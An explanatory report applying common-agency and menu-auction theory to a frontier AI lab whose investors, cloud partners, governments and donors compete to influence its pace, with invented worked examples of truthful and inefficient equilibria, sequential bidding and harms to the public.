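# Common agency: investors, cloud partners, governments and donors competing to influence a frontier AI lab

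## What is common agency, and who are a frontier AI lab's principals?

Common agency is a situation in which several parties, called principals, separately try to influence one decision-maker, called the agent. A firm that pays taxes to two levels of government is a common agent, and so is a sales broker who represents several manufacturers. The general theory goes back to *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), which extended the older theory of one principal and one agent to cases with many principals.

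Frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a similar position. Investors put in money and expect a return. Cloud companies supply the computing power, governments both buy from the labs and regulate them, and some donors fund work that might make a catastrophe less likely. These parties want different things from a lab's plans and mostly deal with it separately. Common agency is a way of working out which plan the lab will choose, and whether they would have chosen the same plan if they had decided together.

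The common agent in this report is the lab, meaning the company, and the AI system is its product. The word "agent" can mislead because in AI it usually means software that acts on its own. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), for instance, applies the law and economics of agency to such software.

### One manager, two masters

Bernheim and Whinston mention a brand manager who answers to both a marketing and a financial vice-president, each with some control over her pay. Suppose she must either run an advertising campaign or save the budget. The numbers below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

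| | Run the campaign | Save the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the marketing vice-president | 8 | 2 |
| Worth to the financial vice-president | 1 | 5 |
| Cost to the manager in extra work | 1 | 0 |
| Total payoff | 8 | 7 |

Each vice-president gives the manager an offer schedule, which lists what a principal will pay for each action the agent might take. Suppose the financial vice-president offers 4 for saving and nothing for the campaign, while the marketing vice-president offers 5 for the campaign and nothing for saving. The manager nets 4 either way after subtracting her extra work, and we assume she breaks the tie in favour of the campaign.

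These choices form an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. The financial vice-president could win the manager over only by offering more than 4, but saving is worth just 4 more to him than the campaign. The marketing vice-president ends up with 3, and would have only 2 if he cut his offer, because the manager would then save the budget. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) states the same idea as two conditions. The agent picks her best option given all the offers, and each principal makes his best offer given the other principals' offers and the agent's response.

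The campaign is also the efficient action, meaning the one with the highest total payoff to the agent and the principals who take part. Payments cancel out of that total because whatever one party pays, another receives. The total also excludes everyone outside the bargain, such as viewers who dislike the advertisements. Efficiency does not determine who gets the money. If the two vice-presidents had cooperated, they could have had the campaign for a payment of 1, just enough to cover the manager's extra work. Because they bid against each other, she gains 4. Competing offers lead to the efficient action in this example, but whether they do in general depends on conditions specified in a theorem about such auctions.

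Bernheim and Whinston's model is a little harder than the example, because the principals cannot see what the agent does. The principals simultaneously announce what they will pay for each possible outcome. After seeing the offers, the agent either acts or declines to take part, and the principals then pay according to the outcome, which everyone observes. Bernheim and Whinston illustrate this with several governments that tax one firm, partly for revenue and partly to reduce its pollution, but cannot watch the plant directly.

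### Delegated and intrinsic common agency

Principals can come to share an agent in two ways. In *delegated* common agency, several parties choose to hand a decision to the same agent. Bernheim and Whinston's main example is wholesale trade, where agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion in sales recorded in the 1972 US census of the trade. In *intrinsic* common agency, the agent already has the right to make a decision that affects other people, who then try to influence it.

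An investor in an AI lab fits the delegated case, because a venture fund chooses to buy shares, lets the managers run the company, and could have bought something else. A regulator fits the intrinsic case, because the models the lab trains and releases affect the public whether or not any official signs a contract with the lab.

In practice, a lab can refuse one investor's terms and take another's money, but it cannot refuse a tax or a safety law unless it leaves the country or gives up the business. Bernheim and Whinston describe governments as having a constitutional power to impose incentive schemes, so a regulator can penalize an action as easily as reward it.

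Some intrinsic principals have no such power. Bernheim and Whinston give the example of an interest group that cares about a politician's vote but has to bargain for it by offering her campaign contributions. They treat such cases as outside the scope of their paper, but later theory covers them. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (2020), for example, models lobbies whose bids must be positive and within their budgets. A donor who worries about AI catastrophe is in much the same position as a lobby. The lab's decisions affect what the donor cares about, but the donor cannot fine the lab or offer more money than the donor has.

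### The principals of a lab

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier AI has no single centre of control and describes the levers that investors, governments and corporate users each hold. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the different parties can see of a lab's work. These papers and some ordinary features of commercial contracts suggest the following picture.

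| Principal | What it wants | What it can offer or withhold | Can it observe what it pays for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | A financial return, and for some a strategic position in AI | Equity, loans, votes, the next round of funding | Revenue and growth, yes; the quality of safety work, mostly not |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | A large and lasting buyer of computing capacity | Chips, data-centre capacity, credits, sometimes equity | How much capacity the lab uses, yes; what the lab uses it for, only in part |
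| Governments | Public safety, military and economic strength, tax revenue | Contracts, subsidies and licences; fines, bans and exclusion from procurement | Reports, audits and incidents, but not capabilities directly |
| Safety-focused donors | A lower risk of catastrophe | Grants, early capital, public approval or criticism | Published research and policies; seldom whether the lab would have done the work anyway |
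| Customers | Useful and reliable models at a low price | Their purchases, or a move to a rival | Results on their own tasks, after some use; rare or hidden faults, seldom |
| Employees | Pay, equity and interesting work; for some, a slower pace | Labour, internal objections, resignation | Much of their own project, less of what the board decides |

The table includes employees as principals because scarce researchers can make their labour depend on what the lab does, although in most economic models the worker is the agent and the firm is the principal. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount two cases from September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the labs were racing toward self-improving systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, stayed but said publicly that the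 company had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence.

The last column probably matters most, because a principal can directly reward only what it can see. Dave and colleagues describe funders who rely on benchmark scores, market adoption, media coverage and past incidents, and regulators who rely on leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news of incidents. On that evidence, principals can reward a high score much more easily than a careful internal test that led the lab to drop a risky training method, since outsiders may never hear of the test.

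Customers value safety to some degree, but the lab does not capture all of that value. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Those firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest less because it is not fully paid for the downstream benefits of its safety work.

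Principals also differ in how much of the lab's behaviour their offers can cover. Theorists distinguish *public* common agency, in which a principal's payment may depend on the agent's whole action, from *private* common agency, in which it depends only on the agent's dealings with that principal. A cloud supplier that bills by the chip-hour is close to the private case, while a government that sets conditions on a model's release is closer to the public one. The lab sees all the offers, but each backer may see only its own. With a single principal, economists can usually restrict attention to contracts in which the agent reports its private information. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) explains that this shortcut fails with several principals, because the agent's information includes what the other principals have offered.

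It is also unclear how many principals a lab has. Bernheim and Whinston treat the shareholders of a public company as one principal even when they disagree, because voting produces a single decision about managers' pay. By the same reasoning, investors who act only through a lab's board count together as one principal, while an investor with a separate supply contract has its own channel of influence. Government agencies, by contrast, often fail to coordinate, so a defence ministry and a competition authority may well count as two principals.

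The rows of the table also overlap. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments regulate companies they depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI employees with valuable shares now fund some of the organisations that evaluate AI companies. The post presents this as a chain of reasoning for readers to test, so it is weak evidence of how large the overlap is. If the overlap is large, some safety donors have a financial stake in the success of the labs they hope to restrain.

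Suppliers and employees have interests that extend beyond any one lab. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that dependence on a few very large cloud providers could spread a governance failure across many AI developers at once. It also includes a comment that each developer's employees are exposed to the recklessness of all the other developers. These are individual remarks, not survey results, but the second helps explain why a worried employee might not feel much safer after persuading only her own employer to slow down.

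### What counts as racing

Capability racing means doing capability work faster than the labs and their principals would choose if they decided jointly. A fast pace that they would all agree on after weighing the risks is not racing in this sense, even if it alarms outsiders.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the labs race, and would last 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The 18-month figure is an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan tunes the strength of the competition so that racing labs reproduce it, and the model then yields the 69-month figure. He describes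 the whole calibration as illustrative, so the gap shows only how far apart the two speeds could be.

Gan's joint payoff includes the labs' own stakes but omits the benefit to consumers and the losses of everyone else. The definition of capability racing above also includes the principals but still excludes outsiders. A pace that is efficient for the labs and all their principals could therefore still be too fast for the public.

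### The lab as one actor

Gan's model treats each lab as one player with one payoff. So does *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. This is a sensible way to study rivalry between labs, but it takes each lab's goal as given, when that goal depends partly on who funds the lab.

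Two labs could have the same leadership and rivals but different backers. If one lab's backers need a public listing within a year and the other's can wait ten years, the first lab will probably move faster. A model that treats each lab as a single actor can represent this only as a difference in the labs' preferences, so it doesn't show that changing the funding terms might slow the first lab down.

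Several authors see this kind of pressure in practice. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, links OpenAI's growth to higher investor expectations and more pressure to expand its infrastructure. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) predicts that investors' expectations at Anthropic will increasingly compete with its mission. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the money already committed, including Anthropic's very large contracts for computing power, will keep the companies from slowing down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to the quarterly demands on public companies. These demands affect Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft directly, but have less effect on Anthropic, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe as still preparing to list in October 2026.

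None of this separates the effect of investors from the effect of rivals. A lab with no outside investors might still race if it feared coming second. *Determining the power of investors over frontier AI labs*, a 2024 forum post, calls the role of investors in the race unclear. The size of their effect still seems unclear, though it is much less doubtful that they exert some pressure.

Common agency examines how principals shape the lab's goal, but it treats the lab as a single decision-maker. A lab's board, chief executive, product teams and safety staff may want different things, and an offer that pleases one of them may alarm another. Bernheim and Whinston partly account for this by allowing the agent's choice to come from a "complex organizational interaction" that can't be modelled as a single maximiser. One of their results still holds in that case: in equilibrium, the principals' combined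 rewards bring about the chosen action at the lowest possible cost. Many of their other results assume an agent who maximises a well-defined payoff.

They also assume that the agent cares only about the sum of the offers and not about who makes them, which is doubtful for a lab with a mission. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that a company's legal structure affects how its board frames decisions and interprets its mission, and that Anthropic has kept a stronger focus on safety than OpenAI but given up some flexibility to do so. If so, two labs could respond differently to the same offers.

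### The nearest existing models

Searches of preprints and the open web found no published common-agency model in which a frontier lab is the agent and its investors, cloud partners, governments and donors are the principals, though they could have missed a working paper in a less accessible archive. For now, applying the theory to labs means starting from general results about common agency and checking whether each result's assumptions hold for a lab.

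The closest use of the formal theory in AI treats a language model, rather than a lab, as the agent. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model the principals as objectives, which are the qualities users want in the model's answers. Each time the model generates the next piece of text, every objective has a score for each candidate and adds an incentive of between zero and that score, scaled by the weight the user gives to the objective. The model then shifts probability toward the candidates with the largest combined incentive while staying close to its original behaviour. Each objective's payoff is the value of the resulting text under that objective minus the incentive it contributed. Chen and colleagues prove that the game has only one equilibrium distribution of outputs. Because the incentives are adjustments to probabilities,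 the proof has no bearing on how a company responds to money.

Dave and colleagues model a set of funders closer to those of a frontier lab. They simulate six AI providers over 40 monthly rounds, with venture, corporate, government and foundation funders who divide fixed pools of money among them. The funders react to the latest results and never promise a payment for each plan a lab might adopt, so the simulation is not a common-agency game. Corporate funders favour providers with a large market share, and the other three types favour providers whose share is growing. All four give providers lower scores for incidents. The government and foundation funders, which represent safety and the health of the wider ecosystem, both score providers by growth in market share multiplied by one minus the incident rate. These rules are modelling choices, not measurements of real funders, but they show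 how a funder with cautious aims can end up paying for growth when growth and incidents are what it can see.

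## How does a menu auction choose the lab's plan, and when is the choice efficient?

The funders in Dave and colleagues' simulation make no promises in advance, but a principal can commit itself to an offer schedule before the lab chooses. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, analysed the case where every principal does so. They began with competitive bidding for government building work, where a contractor may quote one price for the whole project, others for its separate parts, and others again for different specifications. They also meant the model to cover lobbying and other forms of common agency. Unlike in their paper on common agency from the same year, the principals here can see what the agent does and pay for it directly.

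### The rules of the auction

The lab chooses from a list of possible plans. Principal i's gross payoff from plan s, gᵢ(s), is what the plan is worth to it in money before any payment. The lab's cost, d(s), is the money value of whatever it dislikes about the plan. The principals all announce their offer schedules at the same time, where fᵢ(s) is the amount, zero or more, that principal i will pay if the lab adopts plan s. The lab then adopts the plan that maximizes the sum of the offers minus d(s). Each principal pays only what it offered for that plan and keeps gᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s).

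In this model, the principals know one another's payoffs, though the lab need not know them. Bernheim and Whinston concede that this assumption is restrictive but defend it for construction, where rival contractors usually have a good idea of each other's costs.

The floor of zero suits investors and donors. Bernheim and Whinston prove that an auction with a different floor is equivalent to one with a floor of zero, so the model also covers a government that can impose fines. Suppose a regulator may fine the lab up to 5 for some plan. We can add the full fine to the lab's cost and to the plan's worth to the regulator, and treat any part the regulator waives as an offer. No offer is then negative, and everyone ends up with the same money as before.

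### Three plans for one lab

The following example and its numbers are invented. A lab must choose among three plans. The fast plan puts almost all of its computing power into more capable models. The paced plan holds back each new model until after a long series of safety tests, and the balanced plan lies between them. The only principals are an investor and a donor who worries about catastrophe. The lab itself likes the plans equally, so d(s) is zero for all three.

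| | Fast | Balanced | Paced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the investor | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Worth to the donor | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The balanced plan is the efficient action, although it is neither principal's favourite.

Bernheim and Whinston call a principal's offers *truthful* when they mirror what the plans are worth to it. The principal settles on a net payoff, and for each plan it offers whatever the plan is worth above that figure, or zero if the plan is worth less. It then does equally well under every plan it bids on. If the investor settles on 6 and the donor on 3, they make these offers:

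| | Fast | Balanced | Paced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's offer | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Donor's offer | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Lab's income | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The lab takes the balanced plan and earns 4, while the investor nets 6 and the donor 3. The lab would earn 4 from any of the plans, but only the balanced one is stable. If the lab were going to choose the fast plan, the donor could raise its offer for the balanced plan by a cent and net almost 3 instead of nothing.

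To see why these offers form an equilibrium, it helps to have the general test. Bernheim and Whinston prove that a set of offers and a chosen plan form an equilibrium exactly when four conditions hold:

1. No offer is below zero.
2. No other plan gives the lab more, counting all the offers and its own cost.
3. For each principal, no other plan gives that principal and the lab a larger joint payoff, with the other principals' offers counted as income.
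4. For each principal, there is a plan that the lab likes just as much as the chosen one and for which that principal pays nothing.

Under the third condition, no principal can profit by getting the lab to switch plans. If a principal and the lab could jointly get more from another plan, the principal would offer the lab enough to choose it and keep the difference. With the donor's offers in place, the investor and the lab jointly get 10 from the fast plan, 10 from the balanced plan and 7 from the paced plan. With the investor's offers in place, the donor and the lab jointly get 4, 7 and 7 from the same plans. The balanced plan ties for the highest joint payoff in both cases.

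The fourth condition rules out overpaying. If the investor offered money for every plan tied as the lab's favorite, it could cut all those offers by the same small amount without changing the lab's choice. So each principal pays just enough to keep the lab from switching to a plan it would choose without that principal's money. Without the investor's money, the lab would choose the paced plan, for which only the donor has made an offer, of 4.

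### Why truthful offers lead to the efficient plan

In every truthful equilibrium, the lab chooses an efficient plan. To prove this, we can compare the chosen plan with any other. When a principal bids truthfully, its offer for the other plan minus its offer for the chosen plan is at least the other plan's worth to it minus the chosen plan's worth. The difference in offers can be larger because an offer can't fall below zero. If we sum these differences over all the principals and subtract the difference in the lab's costs, we find that the lab would gain at least the change in total payoff by switching. So if the other plan had a higher total payoff, the lab would have chosen it instead.

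Bernheim and Whinston also prove that a truthful equilibrium always exists. In such an equilibrium, no group of principals can net more than the highest total payoff for everyone minus the highest total that the lab and the remaining principals could reach on their own. In the three-plan example, the investor's ceiling is 13 − 7 = 6 and the donor's is 13 − 10 = 3. When there are two principals and the lab is indifferent among the plans, each principal gets exactly its ceiling.

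Each bidder pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other's value. Without the investor, the donor would have had the paced plan, worth 7 to it, instead of the balanced plan, worth 5, and the investor pays the difference of 2. The donor's presence reduces the investor's value from 10 to 8, and the donor also pays 2. These are the payments of the Groves–Clarke mechanism, a procedure for choosing public projects that charges participants for the loss they cause to others. In that procedure, each participant does best to state its true values whatever the others do. A menu auction does not guarantee this, because a bidder pays its own announced offer and so has a reason to offer less than a plan is worth to it.

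In a truthful equilibrium, free riding among donors with similar aims can change who pays but not which plan the lab chooses. Suppose two donors replace the single donor, and each values the plans at half the original figures, which gives 0, 2.5 and 3.5. The truthful equilibria still lead to the balanced plan, and the donors still pay 2 in total, but the theory no longer determines how they split it. Each could pay 1, or one could pay the full 2 and the other nothing.

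### How the balanced plan can lose

Not all equilibria are truthful. For example, the investor might offer 7 for the fast plan and the donor 7 for the paced plan, with each offering nothing for the other two plans. The lab can then earn 7 from either the fast or the paced plan and nothing from the balanced one. If it takes the fast plan, the total falls from 13 to 10, of which the lab gets 7, the investor 3 and the donor nothing.

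Neither principal can improve on this alone:

| Change by one principal | Least it must offer | Worth to it | Net | Net without the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor buys the balanced plan | 7 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Investor stops bidding and the lab goes paced | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Donor buys the balanced plan | 7 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Donor outbids the investor for the paced plan | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The investor cannot keep the fast plan for less than 7 either, because the lab would then switch to the paced plan. Raising an offer for the plan the lab already chooses would only waste money.

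A single principal that wants the balanced plan has to match the other's offer of 7 by itself. Together they value that plan at 13, easily enough to pay for it, but if one offers nothing for it, it makes sense for the other to offer nothing too. Bernheim and Whinston trace the inefficiency in their example to the same cause, a failure to make "serious" offers on every alternative.

The two sides have equal stakes, since the investor gains 7 if the lab takes the fast plan instead of the paced one and the donor gains 7 from the reverse, so the lab could have taken the paced plan without changing anyone's payoff. The inefficiency does not depend on this tie. If the paced plan were worth only 6 to the donor, offers of 6 for the fast plan and 6 for the paced plan would form an equilibrium. The lab would take the fast plan, and the investor would strictly prefer this to letting the lab take the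 paced plan.

Bernheim and Whinston's own example is an object that a seller can divide into two pieces. Bidder A values the first piece at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8, and bidder B values them at 5, 6 and 7. The efficient outcome gives the first piece to A and the second to B, for a total of 12. The paper lists six equilibria, of which four are inefficient:

| Outcome | Equilibria listed | Total value | Seller's income |
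|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the whole object | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Each bidder gets the piece it values less | 3 | 10 | 5 or 6 |
| Each bidder gets the piece it values more | 2 | 12 | 3 or 7 |

The equilibrium in which the seller earns 3 is the truthful one. In one of the inefficient equilibria, both bidders bid on every piece, but their offers for the pieces they value more are too low for the other bidder to gain by adding to them. So an investor has to offer more than a token sum for a balanced plan, enough that the donor is willing to pay the rest of what the lab would need to choose it.

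Bernheim and Whinston found that inefficient equilibria remain even under a standard refinement, which supposes that players sometimes make small mistakes and keeps only the equilibria that could survive them. They add that private information about payoffs may not help either, since a bidder who never expects others to make a serious offer on some plan may still have no reason to make one.

### The lab's income and its principals' disagreement

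The lab earned 4 when its principals bid truthfully and 7 when they ignored the balanced plan, so it has no financial reason to point out their mistake. In truthful equilibria, the lab's income also rises with the conflict between its principals. With two principals and an indifferent lab, that income is the sum of what each principal's favourite plan is worth to that principal, minus the total payoff of the efficient plan. In the example, the investor's favourite is worth 10 to the investor and the donor's is worth 7 to the donor, so the lab earns 10 + 7 − 13 = 4.

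Suppose the fast plan becomes worth 12 to the investor instead of 10. The balanced plan is still efficient, with a total value of 13, and the investor still nets 6. But the donor must now pay 4 for the balanced plan instead of 2, which leaves it with 1 and raises the lab's income to 6. Bernheim and Whinston note the odd general result that a principal that comes to value its favourite action more does not usually gain bargaining power, and only hurts its opponents.

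The lab earns nothing above its cost when both principals have the same favourite plan. At the opposite extreme, when the principals are dividing something of fixed value between them, the lab collects all of that value.

Bernheim and Whinston take the list of actions as given, but the same formula suggests that the lab could gain by shortening it. If the lab could remove the balanced plan before bidding began, only the fast and paced plans would remain, with a best total of 10. The lab would then earn 10 + 7 − 10 = 7 instead of 4, and the principals would jointly lose 6. A lab that cares about its income might therefore present its backers with a starker choice than it really faces. This inference comes from an invented example, and a lab that also cared about its mission might behave quite differently.

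### Whether to expect truthful offers

The efficiency result depends on the assumption that principals bid truthfully. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* says economists have found truthful equilibria a natural prediction because they are easy to calculate, they are efficient, and every principal always has a truthful best reply. Efficiency makes these equilibria desirable but isn't a reason to expect them, so the case for predicting them rests mostly on the best replies and on what happens when bidders can communicate.

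Bernheim and Whinston's first theorem is that, whatever the other principals offer, at least one of a principal's best replies is truthful. To turn any best reply into a truthful one, the principal keeps its offer for the plan the lab chooses and resets its other offers so that they are truthful at the same net payoff. If the lab's choice stays the same, so does the principal's payoff. If the lab switches, it switches to a plan for which the principal has raised its offer, where the new offer leaves the principal with the same net payoff.

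Starting from the bad equilibrium, each principal can switch to truthful offers without losing anything, and each switch lets the other principal gain. The investor is offering 7 for the fast plan and netting 3. It can add an offer of 5 for the balanced plan without losing anything, since the lab still earns more from other plans. The donor then needs to offer only 2 to bring the balanced plan up to 7, and it nets 3 by doing so, up from nothing. The lab moves to the balanced plan. The donor still offers 7 for the paced plan, and can cut this to the truthful 4 without losing anything. The investor can then lower its offers to 4 for the fast plan and 2 for the balanced plan, which brings both principals to the truthful equilibrium.

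The theorem doesn't give the investor a reason to switch first from its single offer to the truthful list, because the investor is exactly as well off with either. Both principals could therefore keep bidding on only one plan for as long as each expects the other to do so.

Bernheim and Whinston ask which equilibria survive when bidders can talk but cannot make binding agreements. They call an equilibrium *coalition-proof* if no group of bidders can agree on a change that would benefit all its members and hold up against further changes by smaller groups within it. With two bidders, an equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other equilibrium is better for both. The bad equilibrium fails this test because the bidders get 3 and 0 in it, but 6 and 3 in the other. Their third theorem shows that all truthful equilibria are coalition-proof, and that every coalition-proof equilibrium leads to an efficient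 plan with the same payoffs as some truthful equilibrium.

Talk of this kind cannot eliminate the lab's income. If the investor and donor agreed to offer nothing and the lab took the balanced plan anyway, the investor would get 8 and the donor 5. But the investor could then offer a cent for the fast plan and get almost 10. The donor would foresee this, so the agreement would collapse.

There are at least three reasons to doubt this, and one is that the principals may never talk. An investor and a safety-minded donor may not know each other, or may not trust each other if they do. Bernheim and Whinston suggest that truthful equilibria may still be focal without communication, meaning that bidders would settle on them because they stand out, but they don't prove it.

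A truthful bidder also has to know a lot about the other bidders. The shape of its offers depends only on its own values, but their level depends on everyone else's. The investor can hold out for a net payoff of 6 because it knows that the paced plan is worth 7 to the donor. If it believed the figure was 5, it would hold out for 8, offering 2 for the fast plan and nothing for the rest. Since the donor offers 2 for the balanced plan and 4 for the paced plan, the lab would choose the paced plan. The total would fall to 10, and the investor would net 3. Contractors may know each other's costs well enough to avoid such errors. A venture fund is less likely to know what a slower pace is worth to a donor, since the donor may have trouble putting a number on it.

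Principals may also avoid truthful bidding because it takes more effort. A truthful bidder must decide what to offer for every plan, including several it does not expect the lab to choose, and it is much simpler to bid for just one. Kirchsteiger and Prat (2001), in *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying*, call an equilibrium natural when each principal offers money for at most one alternative. Subjects in their experiment reached the natural outcome far more often than the truthful one. The bad equilibrium in the three-plan example is natural in this sense.

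Efficiency can survive some departures from truthfulness, however. Martimort and Stole (2008), in *Selecting Equilibria in Common Agency Games*, study two principals who both benefit from a public good and pay one agent to produce it. Imagine two donors who pay a lab for safety research. The lab produces a quantity q at a cost of θ per unit, the research is worth S₁(q) and S₂(q) to the donors, and they offer t₁(q) and t₂(q). If the offers change smoothly with q, three conditions hold at the equilibrium quantity, where a prime marks the effect of a little more research:

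- S₁′ + t₂′ = θ, because the first donor chooses its offer to maximise its joint payoff with the lab.
- S₂′ + t₁′ = θ, for the same reason with the second donor.
- t₁′ + t₂′ = θ, because the lab chooses the quantity that is best for itself.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives S₁′ + S₂′ = θ. The two donors together then value the last unit of research at exactly its cost, which is the condition for an efficient quantity. The equations also imply that, at the chosen quantity, each donor's offer rises at the same rate as its valuation. Martimort and Stole call this local truthfulness. It requires donors to price only small changes around the chosen quantity correctly, which seems much less demanding than pricing remote possibilities correctly too.

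Efficiency requires offers that reward small changes. Martimort and Stole also analyse *forcing* offers, which pay a fixed sum for one exact quantity and nothing for any other. An example would be a grant that a donor pays only if the lab completes one specified programme. Under forcing offers an inefficient quantity can persist, because no donor pays for a small improvement and the lab has no reason to make one on its own. The waste is limited in the equilibria they describe, because the quantity must still be worth more to the donors jointly, after costs, than the sum of what each could get by dealing with the lab alone.

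A lab's principals are more likely to end up with an efficient plan if the lab can vary its pace by degrees and their payments vary with it than if the lab chooses among a few distinct strategies and each principal pays only for its favourite.

### Conditions in the background

Even truthful offers lead to efficiency only under further conditions. One of Bernheim and Whinston's conditions is that a unit of money is worth the same to everybody. *Common Agency and Coordination*, by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, relaxes that condition. The efficiency result still holds in a weaker form: no other feasible combination of action and payments would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

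A principal may also care about what the others pay. An investor with shares in a lab gains when a cloud partner gives the lab more money, whatever the lab does with it. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* finds that truthful equilibria remain efficient with such effects, as long as the effects are small compared with the cost of a principal's own payment. If the effects are large, all the principals and the lab might gain from a general increase in payments, and the argument for efficiency no longer holds. The result also depends on the principals having enough money.

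Efficiency also requires payments to be transfers. A donor's cheque only moves money to the lab, but a campaign that takes up the time of lawyers and scientists consumes real resources. *Inefficient lobbying, populism and oligarchy* models pressure groups that spend real resources in an economy with imperfect commitment. Truthful equilibria in that model are generally inefficient.

Finally, the principals must know the lab's preferences and be able to observe its effort. In Martimort and Stole (2025), *Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information*, the agent has private information about its own preferences. Each principal distorts its offers to keep the agent from profiting from this information, and ignores the harm to the other principals. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) reach a similar conclusion for unobserved effort. When payments cannot be negative, offers stop reflecting the principals'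 preferences and the only equilibrium is inefficient.

### Offers made in turn

Much of the trouble with the bad equilibrium comes from the principals bidding simultaneously. In *Sequential Common Agency*, Prat and Rustichini (1998) change only this, having principals announce offers publicly in a fixed order so that each sees the earlier offers before making its own. Prat and Rustichini had in mind US congressional hearings, where interest groups testify one after another and let legislators infer which decisions they would reward.

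In this version, every equilibrium is efficient if each player's strategy is a best reply at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. The result holds for any order of bidding and does not require offers to be truthful.

In the three-plan example, suppose the investor goes first and offers 2 for the balanced plan and nothing for the other two. The donor can accept the balanced plan for free, which is worth 5 to it, or pay 2 to win the paced plan, which is worth 7. Both options net it 5, and in equilibrium it accepts the balanced plan. The investor then nets 6. If it had opened with 7 for the fast plan, as in the bad equilibrium, it would have netted only 3.

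Prat and Rustichini explain the result by the price the first bidder, here the investor, faces. The more the donor likes a plan, the less the investor has to pay to stop the donor from buying a different one. The investor therefore counts the donor's values as a cost and ends up choosing the plan that is best for all of them. When both bid at once, the investor cannot draw the donor toward the balanced plan this way, because the donor has already committed its money elsewhere.

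The lab does worse, though, earning 2 here instead of the 4 it earns in the truthful equilibrium of the simultaneous auction. Prat and Rustichini call an equilibrium *thrifty* when principals bid only on the plan that the lab will adopt, and they prove that the total paid in it is never more than under truthful simultaneous offers. They note that a politician would prefer simultaneous offers that the lobbies cannot observe, while lobbies in general would prefer to bid openly and in turn. If the comparison carries over, a lab would prefer to keep its negotiations with each backer private, while its backers would do better with published terms.

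The lab's loss is less certain than its choice of plan. The investor in the example could offer up to 7 for the fast plan without changing its own payoff, because the donor would pay enough to keep the balanced plan. The lab's income could then rise to as much as 7, with the donor paying all of the increase. Prat and Rustichini argue that such offers are fragile, since the bidder would lose heavily if its rival failed to respond. But they find that standard refinements based on mistakes do not rule these offers out, and that with three principals there may be no equilibrium that resists every side deal.

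The order of bidding also matters to the principals, because whoever bids first in the thrifty equilibrium pays the whole 2. The investor nets 6 and the donor 5 if the investor goes first, compared with 8 and 3 if the donor does. Each principal therefore has a reason to wait for the other, and Prat and Rustichini's result applies only once something outside the model has settled who goes first.

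## Who is left out of the bargain, and whose money counts for more?

A plan can be efficient for the lab and the principals who bid and still be bad for everyone else. Suppose that, in the three-plan example, the public loses 9 under the fast plan, 5 under the balanced plan and nothing under the paced plan. These losses are in addition to anything the donor already counts in its own values.

| | Fast | Balanced | Paced |
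|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the investor and donor together | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Worth to the public | −9 | −5 | 0 |
| Total for everyone | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The lab still takes the balanced plan, because nobody's offer has changed, but the paced plan is now the best one overall. Compared with the paced plan, the balanced plan leaves the bidders 3 better off and the public 5 worse off. Neither truthful offers nor bidding in turn prevents this, because they lead the lab and its principals to take account only of one another. The public avoids the fast plan only because the donor happens to dislike it too.

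Dixit and colleagues note that their own efficiency theorem has the same limit, but they extend the theorem to cover everyone when the agent gives some weight to everyone's welfare. With payments held fixed, no other choice would then make one person better off without making another worse off. This guarantee is weak, since the balanced plan satisfies it despite having a lower total than the paced plan. Switching to the paced plan would leave the investor 5 worse off.

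Now suppose a government agency bids on the public's behalf. In the truthful equilibrium the lab takes the paced plan. The investor offers 7 for the fast plan and 5 for the balanced one, so the agency and the donor must together pay 7 for the paced plan. The theory doesn't fix how they split this, except that the agency pays at least 3. If it pays 3, the public ends up at −3, better than the −5 it had when nobody bid for it. If the agency pays the full 7, the public ends up at −7, which is worse. Even then the agency would not gain by withdrawing, because the lab would take the fast plan and the public would lose 9.

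### Organised and unorganised groups

The best-known model in which only some of the affected people bid is about tariffs. Grossman and Helpman present it in *Protection for Sale* (1994) and explain the theory plainly in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000). Organised industries offer a politician contributions that depend on the trade policies he adopts. He wants the money for his re-election but also cares about general welfare, and he chooses the policies that maximise a weighted sum of the two. People who belong to no organised group make no offers.

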